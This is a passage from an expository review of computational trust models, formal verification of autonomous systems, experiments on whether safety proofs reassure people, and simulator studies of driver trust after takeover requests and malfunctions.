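The simple count also does not reflect how bad a failure was, so a late delivery and a collision with a cyclist each add one. Jøsang and Ismail allow graded feedback and suggest giving more weight to higher-value transactions. If the dispatcher counted the collision as ten failures, the vehicle's score would fall from 0.75 to about 0.41. But somebody has to choose the number ten, because it can't be derived from the statistics. The order of events also makes no difference unless the designer adds what Jøsang and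 Ismail call a forgetting factor, which shrinks the weight of old outcomes each time a new one arrives.

A good record can also be part of a fraud. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. Weighting feedback by the value of the sale would make this trick harder, because a hundred honest postcard sales would count for little when the seller offered a painting.

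### Goals and beliefs

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object that a probability alone doesn't show the reasons for trust. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter will be accompanied by a young man from her brother's school. The father would ask his son what the young man is like, rather than how probable an assault is. They were answering the economist Oliver Williamson, who thought the word "trust" added nothing to an analysis of risk in commerce. They concede that Williamson would be right if trust were only a subjective probability.

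On their account, only an agent with goals and beliefs can trust, because trusting another party means counting on it for something one wants. The truster believes that the other party is competent and will do the task, and that she needs it or is at least better off relying on it, so she expects to reach her goal. If the other party has a mind, she also believes that it intends to do the task, won't change its mind, and thinks itself capable. When computer scientists apply the account to software, they use "believes" and "intends" as names for parts of a program's internal state.

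Castelfranchi and Falcone do end up with a number, but they build it from these beliefs:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

Each term measures how strongly the truster believes that the condition holds. Suppose the dispatcher is certain that two vehicles intend to deliver and will persist. It gives the first 0.9 for ability but 0.6 for opportunity, because a road may be flooded. It gives the second 0.6 for ability, because its brakes are worn, and 0.9 for opportunity. Both products are 0.54, but the dispatcher should wait for the road to clear for the first vehicle and call a mechanic for the second. Two people with the same overall expectation may decide differently, since one may prefer to give a hard job to a good partner rather than an easy job to a doubtful one.

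Multiplying the terms assumes they are independent, which is hard to reconcile with the belief about self-confidence. Someone who doubts their own ability is less likely to form a firm intention or stick to it, so a low value for one term would often lower the others.

The account handles severe failures better than the simple count does. Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that a truster must also accept the risk, and they let her limit the damage she will accept, regardless of its probability or the reward. A dispatcher with such a limit could refuse to send any vehicle past a school when pupils are leaving, even one with a perfect record.

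Hübner, Ben-Naim and colleagues, including Castelfranchi, also argue that a single number loses important properties of trust. They turned the account into a formal logic, a precise language for statements about agents, with rules for when each statement is true. Engineers can describe a system as a set of states and the possible moves between them, then use a model checker, a program that searches the description, to find out whether a statement such as "the dispatcher trusts vehicle 3 to deliver" is true.

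*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) presents a logic with probabilities and two kinds of trust. Suppose someone relies on a vehicle to deliver groceries. Trusting the vehicle's competence means thinking it likely enough that the vehicle could form some intention that would get the groceries delivered. Trusting its disposition means thinking it likely enough that the groceries will arrive whichever of its possible intentions it forms. If the vehicle could deliver the groceries but might take a better-paid job instead, only trust in its competence would be justified. The full logic is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question in it, so a practical tool has to use a restricted part.

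The longer 2019 version of the paper proves that, for agents who are sure of the system's current state and history, statements about trust reduce to statements about what the other party can or will bring about. These statements no longer refer to the truster's own uncertainty.

Nagat Drawel and colleagues focused more on time. Their logic can express that a dispatcher trusts a vehicle to deliver a crate once someone has loaded it, and they translate such statements into an older temporal logic that existing model checkers can handle. An engineer could then check whether the system can ever reach a state in which the dispatcher trusts a vehicle that will never deliver. But the engineer has to supply the trust relations as part of the model, since the logic doesn't cover why the dispatcher should trust the vehicle.

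*Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) includes an axiom under which all beliefs not based on trust are true, so an agent can be mistaken only in beliefs that depend on trust.

### Whether the vehicle can deliver now

The VESTAS project produced a different model. *Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "typical" trust, which comes from a party's record, from "actual" trust, which comes from what the party can do in the present situation. In this paper and a longer one, *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (2024), an agent trusts a group with a task if it can verify that the group has the ability and knowledge to accomplish the task and intends to do so.

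The formal version has two conditions:

- In every state that the truster cannot tell apart from the present one, the group has a joint action that completes the task at the next step, whatever everyone else does.
- The task is consistent with the intentions that the members of the group have publicly declared.

Suppose a vehicle has made 200 deliveries without a failure, but its battery is nearly flat. Its beta score is above 0.99, but it can't do the job, so a dispatcher that knows about the battery does not trust it in the actual sense. Now suppose the battery is full, but the vehicle doesn't transmit the reading. The dispatcher can't rule out a flat battery, so it still doesn't trust the vehicle, even though the vehicle would have made the delivery.

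Adding members to a trusted group can also destroy trust in it. If a third vehicle that intends a crate to stay in the warehouse joins two that intend to deliver it, the dispatcher no longer trusts the group.

The definition is so strict that the paper's own worked example seems not to meet it. A sender transmits a single bit over an unreliable channel, and the receiver sends back an acknowledgement. Akintunde and colleagues conclude that, from the start, the sender trusts the receiver to complete the exchange. But they check only the states in which the bit has already arrived. The definition also covers the starting state, in which the receiver has nothing to acknowledge and so cannot complete the exchange in one step. They intend to extend the definition to multi-step plans, which almost any real delivery would need.

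Past performance is also harder to leave out than the contrast between "typical" and "actual" suggests. The dispatcher can read a battery gauge, but somebody had to test a battery to learn that a full one lasts 40 kilometres. Akintunde and colleagues let past performance help narrow down the candidates, but its role is probably larger, because the description of what each vehicle can do also depends on it.

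Some of the same researchers have also modelled actual trust in Event-B, a method in which engineers start with a simple mathematical model, add detail in stages and prove that each stage is consistent with the last. *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B* (Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah, 2023) starts with a vehicle's ability, then adds the truster's knowledge of that ability, and then the vehicle's commitment to the task. In its example, an agent trusts a vehicle to deliver five kilograms of groceries but not to pick up passengers.

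*Formal Modeling of Trust in AI-Driven Autonomous Delivery Vehicles* (Altamimi, Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah, 2025) extended this to a system for assigning deliveries. Every vehicle starts out untrusted, and the system assigns it a task only after it has met all three conditions. Software completed about 90 per cent of the proofs automatically, and the researchers did the rest by hand. The proofs show, among other things, that no task in the model starts without a vehicle labelled "trusted", but they don't show that deliveries arrive. The model treats trust as all or nothing and assumes perfect communication and no malicious agents, and nobody has tried it on real vehicles.

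### How trust should change

A designer who wants people to trust a system could require their trust to stay above some level, say 0.7, at all times. Salehi Fathabadi (2026), in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, argues against this kind of requirement. A passenger who went on trusting a shuttle at 0.9 after it had hit two parked cars would satisfy it perfectly. The paper proposes instead to specify how trust should respond to evidence, in a language called Trust Evolution Temporal Logic. Its central formula, lightly simplified, is:

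G( E(user, evidence) → F( A(user, evidence, criteria) ) )

G means "at all times" and F means "eventually". E means that the user takes in evidence about the system, and A means that her trust then changes according to an update rule that meets stated criteria. Put together, the formula means that whenever a user takes in new evidence, her trust must at some point adjust to it appropriately. Appropriate changes would include losing trust in proportion to the seriousness of an error and regaining it after consistently good performance. Trust should also respond to real evidence rather than superficial signals, and similar experiences should affect different groups of users similarly.

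This is a better target than a threshold because it requires trust to be calibrated, not just increased. *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) has a similar aim for teams of people and software agents.

However, the formula does not specify the update rule or the criteria, which determine whether a change in trust is appropriate. The beta model could supply them, and a collision would then again count the same as a late delivery. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so the requirement would be met even if a passenger took ten years to lose her trust in a dangerous shuttle.

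It is also unclear who has to satisfy the formula. In the paper's main illustration, the "user" is an autonomous vehicle that revises its trust in traffic signals. An engineer can program a vehicle to do that, but not a passenger. To verify the formula for people, researchers would need a reliable model of how people change their minds, which the paper doesn't provide.

The logic is still a sketch. Salehi Fathabadi acknowledges that no tool can check its formulas and that nobody has tried it with users. *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019) is less ambitious but starts from data. It measured people's trust over time and used an established logic to look for patterns in how each person's trust changed. That logic attaches a time interval to "eventually", so a researcher can check whether someone's trust recovered within, say, two minutes of a fault.

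If engineers did monitor trust in this way, they would have to decide how to respond to the results. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) points out that a system might need to behave differently when people's trust in it changes, even if it is perfectly safe, and that a necessary change in behaviour might reduce that trust. For example, a shuttle that learned to brake later could be just as safe and still frighten its regular passengers.

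### What the formulas leave out

The table compares the approaches with features of trust that social scientists and philosophers have emphasised.

| | Scores from experience | Goals and beliefs | Actual trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Central | One source of beliefs among several | Used only to narrow the choice |
| Present context | In Marsh's model, but not in the simple beta score | Yes, as opportunity | Central |
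| Vulnerability | In Marsh's threshold | Yes, as accepted risk | Very little |
| Betrayal | In Marsh's later work, without the feeling | As a mistaken belief about someone's intentions | No |
| Institutions | No, apart from weighting reports by their source | Partly, as rules and guarantees | No |
| A leap beyond reasons | Hidden in the starting value | As belief without evidence | No |

Actual trust is the furthest from the social-science definitions. For Mayer and colleagues, trust does not depend on being able to check on the other party, while Akintunde and colleagues require the truster to verify the other party's ability first. The truster can still come to harm if the model is wrong or if the vehicle doesn't act on its declared intention. But the definition leaves out her willingness to take that risk, so it is closer to a test of trustworthiness. This may be an advantage for a dispatcher,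 which has no feelings and only needs to choose a vehicle that will deliver.

Betrayal is hard to represent in all of these models. The simple beta score falls by the same amount whether a firm's vehicle loses a crate in a flood or the firm steals the crate and sells it. Castelfranchi and Falcone's model distinguishes the two cases, because the flood lowers the belief about opportunity and the theft lowers the belief about intention. The actual-trust model assumes that declared intentions are true, so a planned theft does not reduce trust until the crate is gone.

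Trust based on institutions is also hard to write as a formula. A passenger may board a shuttle because a regulator has licensed it, without knowing the regulator's record. A programmer could enter the licence as a report from a reliable witness, since Jøsang and Ismail give more weight to reports from well-regarded sources. But the program would then need a score for the regulator, and another for whoever supplied that score.

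Möllering's leap, the step from incomplete reasons to trust, is the hardest part of trust to write as a formula. Castelfranchi and Falcone call belief without evidence "faith" and add it to belief with evidence, treating the two as the same kind of thing. Marsh rules out complete trust because someone who no longer considers the risk is believing blindly, not trusting. Yet both scoring models need a number before there is any experience to calculate one from. Marsh uses the agent's basic inclination to trust, and the beta model uses 0.5. A dispatcher that sends its first crate with an unknown vehicle acts on that number before it has any evidence from that vehicle's deliveries.

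## Safety proofs and the people they are meant to reassure

Engineers apply formal methods more often to machines than to people's trust in them. Formal verification, which checks a system mathematically, can provide stronger evidence than testing, because tests cover only the situations somebody tried. But few people who ride in a shuttle or work beside a robot could follow a proof, and it isn't clear that hearing about one would reassure them, or that it should.

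### How engineers verify a system

Engineers start with a model, a simplified mathematical description of the system. Suppose a shuttle's doors can be open or closed and the shuttle can be moving or stopped, which gives four states. The shuttle begins stopped with its doors open. The doors can open or close only while it is stopped, and it can start moving only when they are closed.

The engineers then state the property they want, that the shuttle never moves with its doors open. A model checker starts from the first state and follows every permitted transition until it finds no new states. Here it reaches three of the four states but not the fourth, in which the shuttle is moving with its doors open, so the model has the property.

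Now suppose someone adds an emergency handle that opens the doors at any time. The checker reports a counterexample, a sequence of moves that breaks the property: the doors close, the shuttle moves off, and someone pulls the handle. The engineers might make the handle cut the motor as well. If their model treats a shuttle without power as stopped, the check will now succeed. The proof is correct for that model, but the model leaves out momentum, and a real shuttle would roll on for several metres with its doors open. A useful report therefore states the property, the model and the assumptions along with the result.

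Real systems have too many states to list by hand, and often too many for a computer. Thirty yes-or-no variables allow more than a billion combinations. Engineers can instead use proof by refinement, as in the Event-B models of delivery vehicles. They might prove the property for the model with only doors and motion, then add a door sensor and a controller that relies only on the sensor's reading. Rodin, the software for Event-B, generates the statements they must prove to show that the new version does nothing the old one ruled out. If the sensor can read "closed" while the doors are open, one of the proofs will fail. The engineers must then change the design or write down the assumption that the sensor is always right.

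PRISM is a model checker for systems that involve chance. An engineer enters the probability that a sensor misses an obstacle, and PRISM calculates the probability of a collision during a trip. The calculation can be very accurate even if the probabilities entered are guesses.

Neural networks are harder to verify because their behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, describe how verification can work for a program that recommends investments. The property to be proved is that every customer who dislikes risk gets a portfolio labelled "low-risk". A specialised program either finds a possible customer for whom this fails or proves that none exists. Their claim that a system verified in this way can operate safely in the real world goes too far, because the proof does not cover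 whether the portfolios deserve the label, and a cautious customer could still lose money.

For a camera, even stating the property is difficult, because nobody has a formula that picks out every image containing a pedestrian. Engineers therefore cannot use a solver to check that a network detects them all. They can check that slightly darkening one photograph does not change the network's output, but that is a much weaker property. Salehi Fathabadi adds that verifying neural networks still scales poorly, and suggests proving high-level properties while using statistics and monitoring for the learned parts. For example, the engineers might prove that the shuttle brakes whenever its software reports a pedestrian, and measure how often the software misses one. The agenda of the 2026 workshop *AI and the verification of autonomous systems* includes identifying situations in which autonomy without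 AI may be preferable because it is easier to verify.

### Safety cases

No single proof covers a whole shuttle, so engineers combine proofs with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that the shuttle is acceptably safe on one route at up to 25 kilometres an hour. A proof could support the narrower claim that the controller applies the brakes within a fifth of a second of any obstacle report. Track tests could show that the brakes then stop the shuttle in time, and recorded trips could show how often the sensors miss something. The engineers also have to explain why these claims together are enough to support the main one. A reviewer can challenge any of the claims or point out that one is missing.

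Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, describe two methods for building safety cases, AMLAS for a machine-learning component and SACE for a whole autonomous system in its surroundings. They mention a study in which an AI tool classified skin lesions more accurately than clinicians, but only when the images resembled its training images, and did significantly worse on others. A safety case for that tool would need evidence about the images a particular clinic takes as well as about the tool's overall accuracy.

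They also reviewed 22 projects supported by an assurance programme at the University of York. Only one, on AI for the Welsh ambulance service, used a method for studying the wider work system, which includes the staff, tasks, equipment and organisation around the technology. Another project formally verified parts of the software for fruit-farming robots, and the reviewers thought it would have gained a lot from such a study. A robot that always stops when a picker comes near may be safe in the model, but pickers paid by the kilo might learn to switch it off.

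### Two sensors in fog

Suppose a shuttle's main sensor misses 1 obstacle in 100 and its backup misses 2 in 100. An obstacle goes undetected only if both sensors miss it. If their failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.01 × 0.02, or 1 in 5,000. The chance of at least one double miss in 1,000 encounters with obstacles is then:

1 − (1 − 0.0002)^1,000 ≈ 0.18

Suppose the regulator allows at most one double miss per 1,000 obstacles. The engineers enter their figures in PRISM, and the shuttle passes easily.

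But fog can affect both sensors at once. If the backup fails in half the cases where the main sensor fails, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200, and the shuttle no longer meets the requirement.

| | Independent failures | Backup fails half the time the main sensor fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both miss an obstacle | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Average number of double misses in 1,000 encounters | 0.2 | 5 |
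| Chance of at least one in 1,000 encounters | About 18% | About 99% |

Testing each sensor separately might not reveal the problem. The backup could still miss 2 obstacles in 100 overall if it missed only about 1.5 in 100 of those the main sensor detected. Each sensor would then have the failure rate the engineers assumed, but both would miss the same obstacle 25 times as often as calculated. The engineers would have to test both sensors on the same obstacles, including in fog, to discover this.

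An expert who read the full report would see that it assumes independent failures and could ask whether that holds in bad weather. A passenger who hears only that the shuttle is "verified" has no reason to trust it less in fog. She also doesn't learn that even the favourable result leaves nearly a one-in-five chance of a double miss in 1,000 encounters, or that the result doesn't cover the doors.

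The shuttle's operator could tell a passenger more without any mathematics: "In clear weather, the two sensors together miss about one obstacle in 5,000. We have not shown this for fog." Some passengers would rightly trust the shuttle less after reading that, at least in fog.

### Proofs without trust

In the 2025 paper on the "trust-safety divide", Salehi Fathabadi argues that safety proofs do not create trust, partly because almost nobody outside formal methods can read them. Railway operators and hospital administrators can't, and even regulatory inspectors struggle. The paper's example is an automatic train controller proven never to cause a collision under specified track conditions. Its operators may still distrust it because they can't see why it makes particular decisions, and they may then override it, making the railway less safe and less efficient.

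The 2026 paper calls it "certification theatre" when a system meets its formal requirements but people's concerns about understanding, control and accountability remain. For example, engineers might verify that a medical AI system is accurate and fair. Doctors could still distrust it because they don't understand how it reaches a diagnosis, and administrators could hesitate because nobody has settled who is liable. Translating the proof into plain language afterwards may not help, since the proof may not address either group's concerns.

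Salehi Fathabadi therefore proposes "participatory verification", in which stakeholders help decide what the engineers should prove. It begins with workshops where stakeholders discuss their values and disagreements. The engineers turn those values into formal constraints, which the stakeholders review. The engineers then check the model against the constraints and explain what they proved and under which assumptions. Stakeholders can also challenge the assumptions, which may be the most useful part of the proposal. For example, a bus driver who has worked the shuttle's route for years could tell the engineers that it is foggy every November.

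The paper sketches some properties for coordinating autonomous vehicles. One gives pedestrians' safety priority over traffic flow when pedestrians are present. A second requires that every routing decision come with a comprehensible explanation and that people can override it. The formula for the second property treats "comprehensible" as either true or false of an explanation, although an explanation that is clear to a traffic engineer may baffle a passenger. Somebody would have to test explanations on people before a model checker could use the term. The guaranteed override is also hard to reconcile with the train example, in which overrides made the system less safe. Stakeholders may ask for a control that puts them in more danger, and the proposal offers no obvious way to prevent this except persuasion.

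The paper would also divide responsibility for an outcome among the parties, in shares that add up to 1. If the shuttle hit something in fog, both sensors would have contributed, even though each had failed no more often than expected. The mistake was the engineers' assumption that the sensors would fail independently. A formula that considered only the parts of the shuttle would give each sensor half the responsibility and the engineers none.

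Both are position papers, and the 2026 paper describes its case study as illustrative, not as work that was carried out. The 2025 paper calls the idea that proof equals trust "demonstrably false", but it cites surveys such as one in which only 44 per cent of people felt comfortable with businesses using AI. These respondents were not judging verified systems, so their discomfort cannot show how verification affects trust. Measuring that effect requires an experiment in which only some participants are told about the verification.

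### Experiments on telling people

No published experiment appears to have done this with a vehicle or a robot. The closest is the study by Tausch and colleagues, who recruited 520 people online in Germany and asked them to imagine that they had inherited €100,000. They had to decide how much of it to let an adviser invest. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four advisers:

- an AI adviser called FinBot, with no information about its quality;
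- FinBot with a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body well known for checking cars;
- FinBot with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly;
- a certified human adviser called Holger Müller.

The proof did not raise trust, although the researchers had expected it to raise trust most. On a scale from one to five, average trust was 3.16 for FinBot with no assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof, and the differences were not statistically significant. The sample was big enough to reveal a large benefit. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the proof's true effect probably lay between a fall of about a third of a point and a rise of about a tenth.

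The results for money are less clear. People gave the verified FinBot €56,020 on average and the one without assurance €51,673, with medians of €65,000 and €50,000. These differences were not significant either, and the averages are compatible with verification having any effect from a small fall to a rise of about €12,000. Tausch and colleagues nonetheless suggest that verification may influence behaviour without people noticing.

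The proof did make people feel they understood the adviser better. Their average rating of their own understanding was 2.95 with no assurance and 3.30 with the proof. The researchers did not test whether they actually understood the adviser better, and had not explained verification at length. If shuttle passengers reacted similarly, they would feel better informed after hearing the word "verified" but still know nothing about the fog.

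Participants then learned that the adviser had either gained 10 per cent a year for five years or lost 3 per cent a year. This result had a much larger effect on trust, with a gap of 1.25 standard deviations between the two groups, even though the researchers had told participants that market conditions were partly responsible. A single outcome is weak evidence of an adviser's quality, and a proof that covers every customer should count for more. The researchers found no clear sign that people punished a verified adviser more harshly for failing, although they had expected this.

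The money was imaginary, and the researchers acknowledge that trust matters less when people have nothing to lose. The description of the verified FinBot also included a warning that the proof did not guarantee appropriate standards and processes in FinBot's work, which may have weakened the effect. Someone about to get into a driverless vehicle might consider both the proof and the warning more carefully.

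Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025), in *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. In their survey of 200 people, 86.5 per cent agreed that they would be more willing to use a password manager if it were "mathematically correct". But 76.5 per cent said the same about a certificate from the "Password Manager Security Group", which the researchers had invented, so respondents seem to have welcomed almost any claim that sounded good. The survey also had no comparison group judging the same product without the claim, so it cannot show that verification made anyone more willing to use it.

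Their earlier interviews are more informative about what people think "verified" means. Ten people used a password manager that showed a green icon beside supposedly verified features. Three of them concluded that the whole product was verified, and one said this was because the icon appeared in several places. In the survey, more than half of the respondents mentioned security when explaining their answers, although a proof covers security only if the property being proved concerns security. A passenger could similarly assume that a proof about the shuttle's brakes covers the whole shuttle.

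People may also be reassured by a description of a technology whether or not the technology exists. *The Importance of Being Earnest* reports randomised trials with 1,457 people who were considering whether to share their data. One group read about a real technology for protecting privacy, another about a fictional one, and a control group about something else. Both descriptions raised trust and willingness to share, but they did not improve discrimination, in the sense used in the first section.

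Better explanations do not necessarily make people more willing to use a technology. Carreira (2026), in *The Limits of Education in Driving Adoption of Security Technologies*, describes two surveys, with 966 participants in all, about trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer chip that shield data from other software. Plain descriptions of the attacks the technology prevents helped people understand it, but did not make them more willing to use services with it than other descriptions did. Many worried about how long a company would keep their data or whether its staff would misuse it, neither of which the technology controls. In the first survey, participants correctly answered 86.5 per cent of questions about the technology's protections but only 71.5 per cent of those about its limits. In the second, adding a list of frequently asked questions sometimes made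 answers about the limits less accurate.

Carreira has designed an experiment to test how people respond to learning the limits of a safety proof. Some participants would learn only that a product is formally verified, and others that it is "mathematically correct". A third group would learn which parts the proof covers, and a fourth would also learn what it doesn't cover. The experiment would measure participants' willingness to use the product and whether they overestimate what the proof establishes. The fourth group's results matter most. If those people made fewer mistakes about the proof but were less willing to use the product, the explanation would have improved their judgement but worked against the company's interests.

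People may gain more from checking what a proof is about than from hearing that it exists. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that translates students' written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Students who doubted a proof did not immediately become more confident when they saw the whole of it marked as verified. Their confidence rose as they checked that the computer's version of each step matched what they had meant. The students were judging their own mathematics, which is easier than judging somebody else's shuttle, but passengers could make a similar check of the property being proved. Even if they can't check a proof about double misses, they can say whether "in clear weather" describes their journeys.

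### Leaving the proofs to regulators

Perhaps passengers don't need to understand safety proofs. People fly without having read an aircraft's safety case because they believe competent inspectors have read it. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) similarly argues that public trust in AI requires a regulatory system that people can see working, with documentation that outsiders can audit. This view also fits Luhmann's account of trust.

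*In seal we trust?*, by Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), provides some evidence for this view. They found that seals of approval generally did not raise trust in AI systems, but that trust did increase among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants understood verification seals least, yet wanted verification most. They apparently wanted somebody to check the systems even if they could not follow the checks themselves. However, the TÜV certificate in Tausch and colleagues' experiment did not raise trust, even though it came from an inspector that most Germans know.

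The arrangement also depends on regulators who can find weak assumptions in a safety case. If Salehi Fathabadi is right that inspectors struggle with the output of proof software, the public would be relying on inspectors who themselves rely on the manufacturer. Lloyd's Register Foundation, which funds safety research, supports a programme at York that teaches regulators and others what to ask manufacturers. For the shuttle, a trained inspector would ask whether the engineers had tested the two sensors together in bad weather.

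Passengers can rely on a regulator to check a proof, but choosing what to prove partly depends on values. An inspector has no special expertise in deciding how long passengers should wait so that the shuttle can give cyclists more room. Participatory verification makes more sense for that kind of question than for checking proofs.

A regulator's approval is also not enough for people who have to act when something goes wrong. For example, a remote operator who supervises the shuttles needs to know before fog arrives that the sensor figures apply only in clear weather.

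## Takeover requests and malfunctions in automated cars

Like that remote operator, the driver of a partly automated car may have to act within seconds when the software reaches its limits. The engineering body SAE International sorts automated cars into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, she may play a game or watch a film, as long as she takes over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car can drive without her help within a stated area or set of conditions.

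A takeover request is an automated car's signal that the driver needs to take control. For example, a car on a motorway may approach roadworks where the lane markings have disappeared. Its software detects that the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, so it shows a message and sounds a tone. The driver looks up from her phone, works out what the traffic is doing and takes the wheel, and the automation switches off. She may not have long to do this. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) gave drivers in a simulator four seconds between the message and the automation switching off.

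A takeover request works as a safety mechanism, because the software has detected a limit and alerted someone who can deal with it. But the automation has also stopped doing the driving, which is the job the driver switched it on to do, so the request could either raise or lower her trust. A malfunction is less ambiguous, because the software goes wrong in conditions it ought to handle and may give no warning.

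### Trust before and after an interruption

Researchers at Ulm University in Germany tracked drivers' trust through such events in two simulator experiments. In the first, 31 people with an average age of 24 travelled 23 miles along a motorway in a Level 3 car that could overtake by itself. They played Tetris on a tablet and could win a prize for a high score, but an accident or traffic offence would reset the score to zero. The researchers paused the simulation after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres, and after each handover, to ask participants to rate their trust from one to seven.

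Every participant received two takeover requests. Sixteen also experienced a malfunction halfway through, when the car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. This event combined a fault with a safety mechanism, the safe stop, which kept the fault from causing a crash. All participants had experienced a request and a safe stop during practice, but nobody had told them why the car might malfunction.

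The second experiment, with 47 people, left out the takeover requests and tested whether advance information would reduce the effect of a malfunction. About half the participants learned beforehand that glare from a large white surface, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger a safe stop. They also experienced a safe stop in practice. The others heard only that the car had a safe mode. Roughly half of each group then experienced a malfunction during the drive.

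The table gives average trust just before each event, just after it and at the next pause.

| Event | Before | Just after | Next rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request, all drivers | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Malfunction, first experiment | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second takeover request, no earlier malfunction | 5.72 | 5.12 | 5.02 |
| Second takeover request, earlier malfunction | 5.99 | 5.80 | 5.50 |
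| Malfunction, second experiment, little information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction, second experiment, full information | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The first takeover request reduced drivers' trust by about a quarter of a point, but it had recovered by the next rating. The malfunction in the first experiment reduced it by more than twice as much, but a single successful overtaking manoeuvre restored it. By the seventh manoeuvre, trust did not differ reliably between people who had experienced the malfunction and those who hadn't.

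Drivers recovered their trust much faster than a statistical model would justify. On Jøsang and Ismail's simple count, a car with three successful manoeuvres scores 0.8. A failure lowers the score to 0.67, and the car needs four more successes to get back to 0.8, whereas the drivers regained their trust after only one. They may have been too forgiving, but they had seen that the car stops safely when it malfunctions.

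The second takeover request had a more lasting effect. Among people who had experienced no malfunction, it reduced trust about as much as the malfunction had among the others, and trust was still slightly lower after the automation had resumed. Perhaps drivers dismiss one request as an exception but take two as a sign that the car can't drive itself reliably. However, the researchers took only one more rating, using a longer questionnaire, so trust might have recovered later.

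In the second experiment, the malfunction lowered trust by about half a point among people with little information and hardly at all among those who knew why it might happen. Hearing about the glare didn't reliably lower trust before the main drive, which averaged 5.19 with the information and 5.33 without it. The informed group had also practised a safe stop, but the explanation probably mattered more than the practice, because everyone in the first experiment had practised one too and trust still fell.

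This is encouraging for teaching passengers a system's limits, but only 11 or 12 people in each information group experienced the malfunction. The researchers tested for a drop within each group but did not test whether one drop was bigger than the other. Judging by their published figures, the difference between the drops could well be due to chance.

### How long one failure matters

Other researchers have also found that trust falls immediately after a failure, though they disagree about how completely it recovers. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people watched YouTube in a simulated Level 3 car. On their last drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. The first swerve lowered trust by about a third, whether it came early or late in the drive. The researchers tracked recovery among the drivers whose first swerve came early.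 Their trust began to rise within ten seconds after the second swerve ended and eventually returned to its earlier level. These drivers also watched the road more when the car failed and less once it was driving normally again.

Even people who are only watching an automated car adjust their trust quickly. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), participants rated their trust after each of 20 video clips. Their ratings changed sharply after a clip that showed a failure and changed again after the next clip without one.

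Regaining trust quickly is sensible only if the cause of the malfunction has gone away. The two swerves in Ebinger and colleagues' study were about five kilometres apart, or a little over two minutes at 130 km/h. A driver who had gone back to her video after the first could easily have missed the start of the second.

Mishler (2019), in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, found a more lasting effect. In this study, 122 students each made seven simulated drives and met a hazard on the fourth. The car avoided the hazard for some students, issued a takeover request for others, and failed to react for the rest. Trust fell after both the request and the failure, but not when the car avoided the hazard. Trust then recovered only partly over the last three drives.

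The students who received a takeover request were right to trust their car less than did those whose car avoided the hazard, because a car that needs a driver's help is less capable than one that doesn't. They would have been wrong only if they had trusted it as little as a car that drove on despite the hazard.

### Emergency braking on snow

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver fails to react to an obstacle. Typical systems assume a dry road and brake at the last moment, because drivers might switch off a system that often braked unnecessarily.

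Koglbauer and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems Adapted to Snowy Road Conditions*, tested an emergency braking system that brakes earlier on snow. They put 96 drivers aged 20 to 75 in a simulator, where the car approached a stationary vehicle at 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h). The drivers were told to watch and not react. The conventional system began to brake 1.2 seconds before the expected collision on both dry and snowy roads, while the adapted system began 1.9 seconds before it on snow.

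Those extra 0.7 seconds were probably enough to prevent a crash. With the friction the researchers assumed for snow, a car at this speed needs about 11 metres to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes. The conventional system began braking 9.6 metres from the obstacle, and the adapted one began at 15.2 metres.

Drivers noticed the difference on snow, where 99 per cent thought the conventional system braked too late, compared with 34 per cent for the adapted one. The conventional system was found useful by 36 per cent of drivers and the adapted one by 92 per cent. Drivers also felt safer with the adapted system and trusted it more, and both effects were large. They trusted the conventional system less on snow than on dry roads, so they distinguished between road conditions as well as between systems.

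Drivers had read a briefing about both systems, so they could have guessed which one the researchers expected to do better. The simulated car also received an exact value for the road's grip, which engineers at the time had no reliable way to measure in a real car. A real system would brake too late if it overestimated the grip and unnecessarily if it underestimated it.

Late braking may damage trust more than needless braking. Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020) tested a simulated car with collision alarms and emergency braking, and found that missed obstacles harmed trust more than false alarms did. But engineers choosing between these errors also have to consider safety, since a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind.

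Automatic braking and takeover requests differ partly in who has to act. When the car brakes by itself, the driver does nothing and can see both the obstacle and the result. She may not see what the problem is when she receives a takeover request, and if she reacts badly, the crash will seem to be her fault.

But the experiments also made different comparisons. Koglbauer and colleagues compared a good brake with a poor one in the same emergency, while the Ulm researchers compared trust after a request with trust a few minutes earlier, when nothing was wrong. A fairer test of takeover requests would compare a car that warns its driver about a problem with one that has the same problem but gives no warning.

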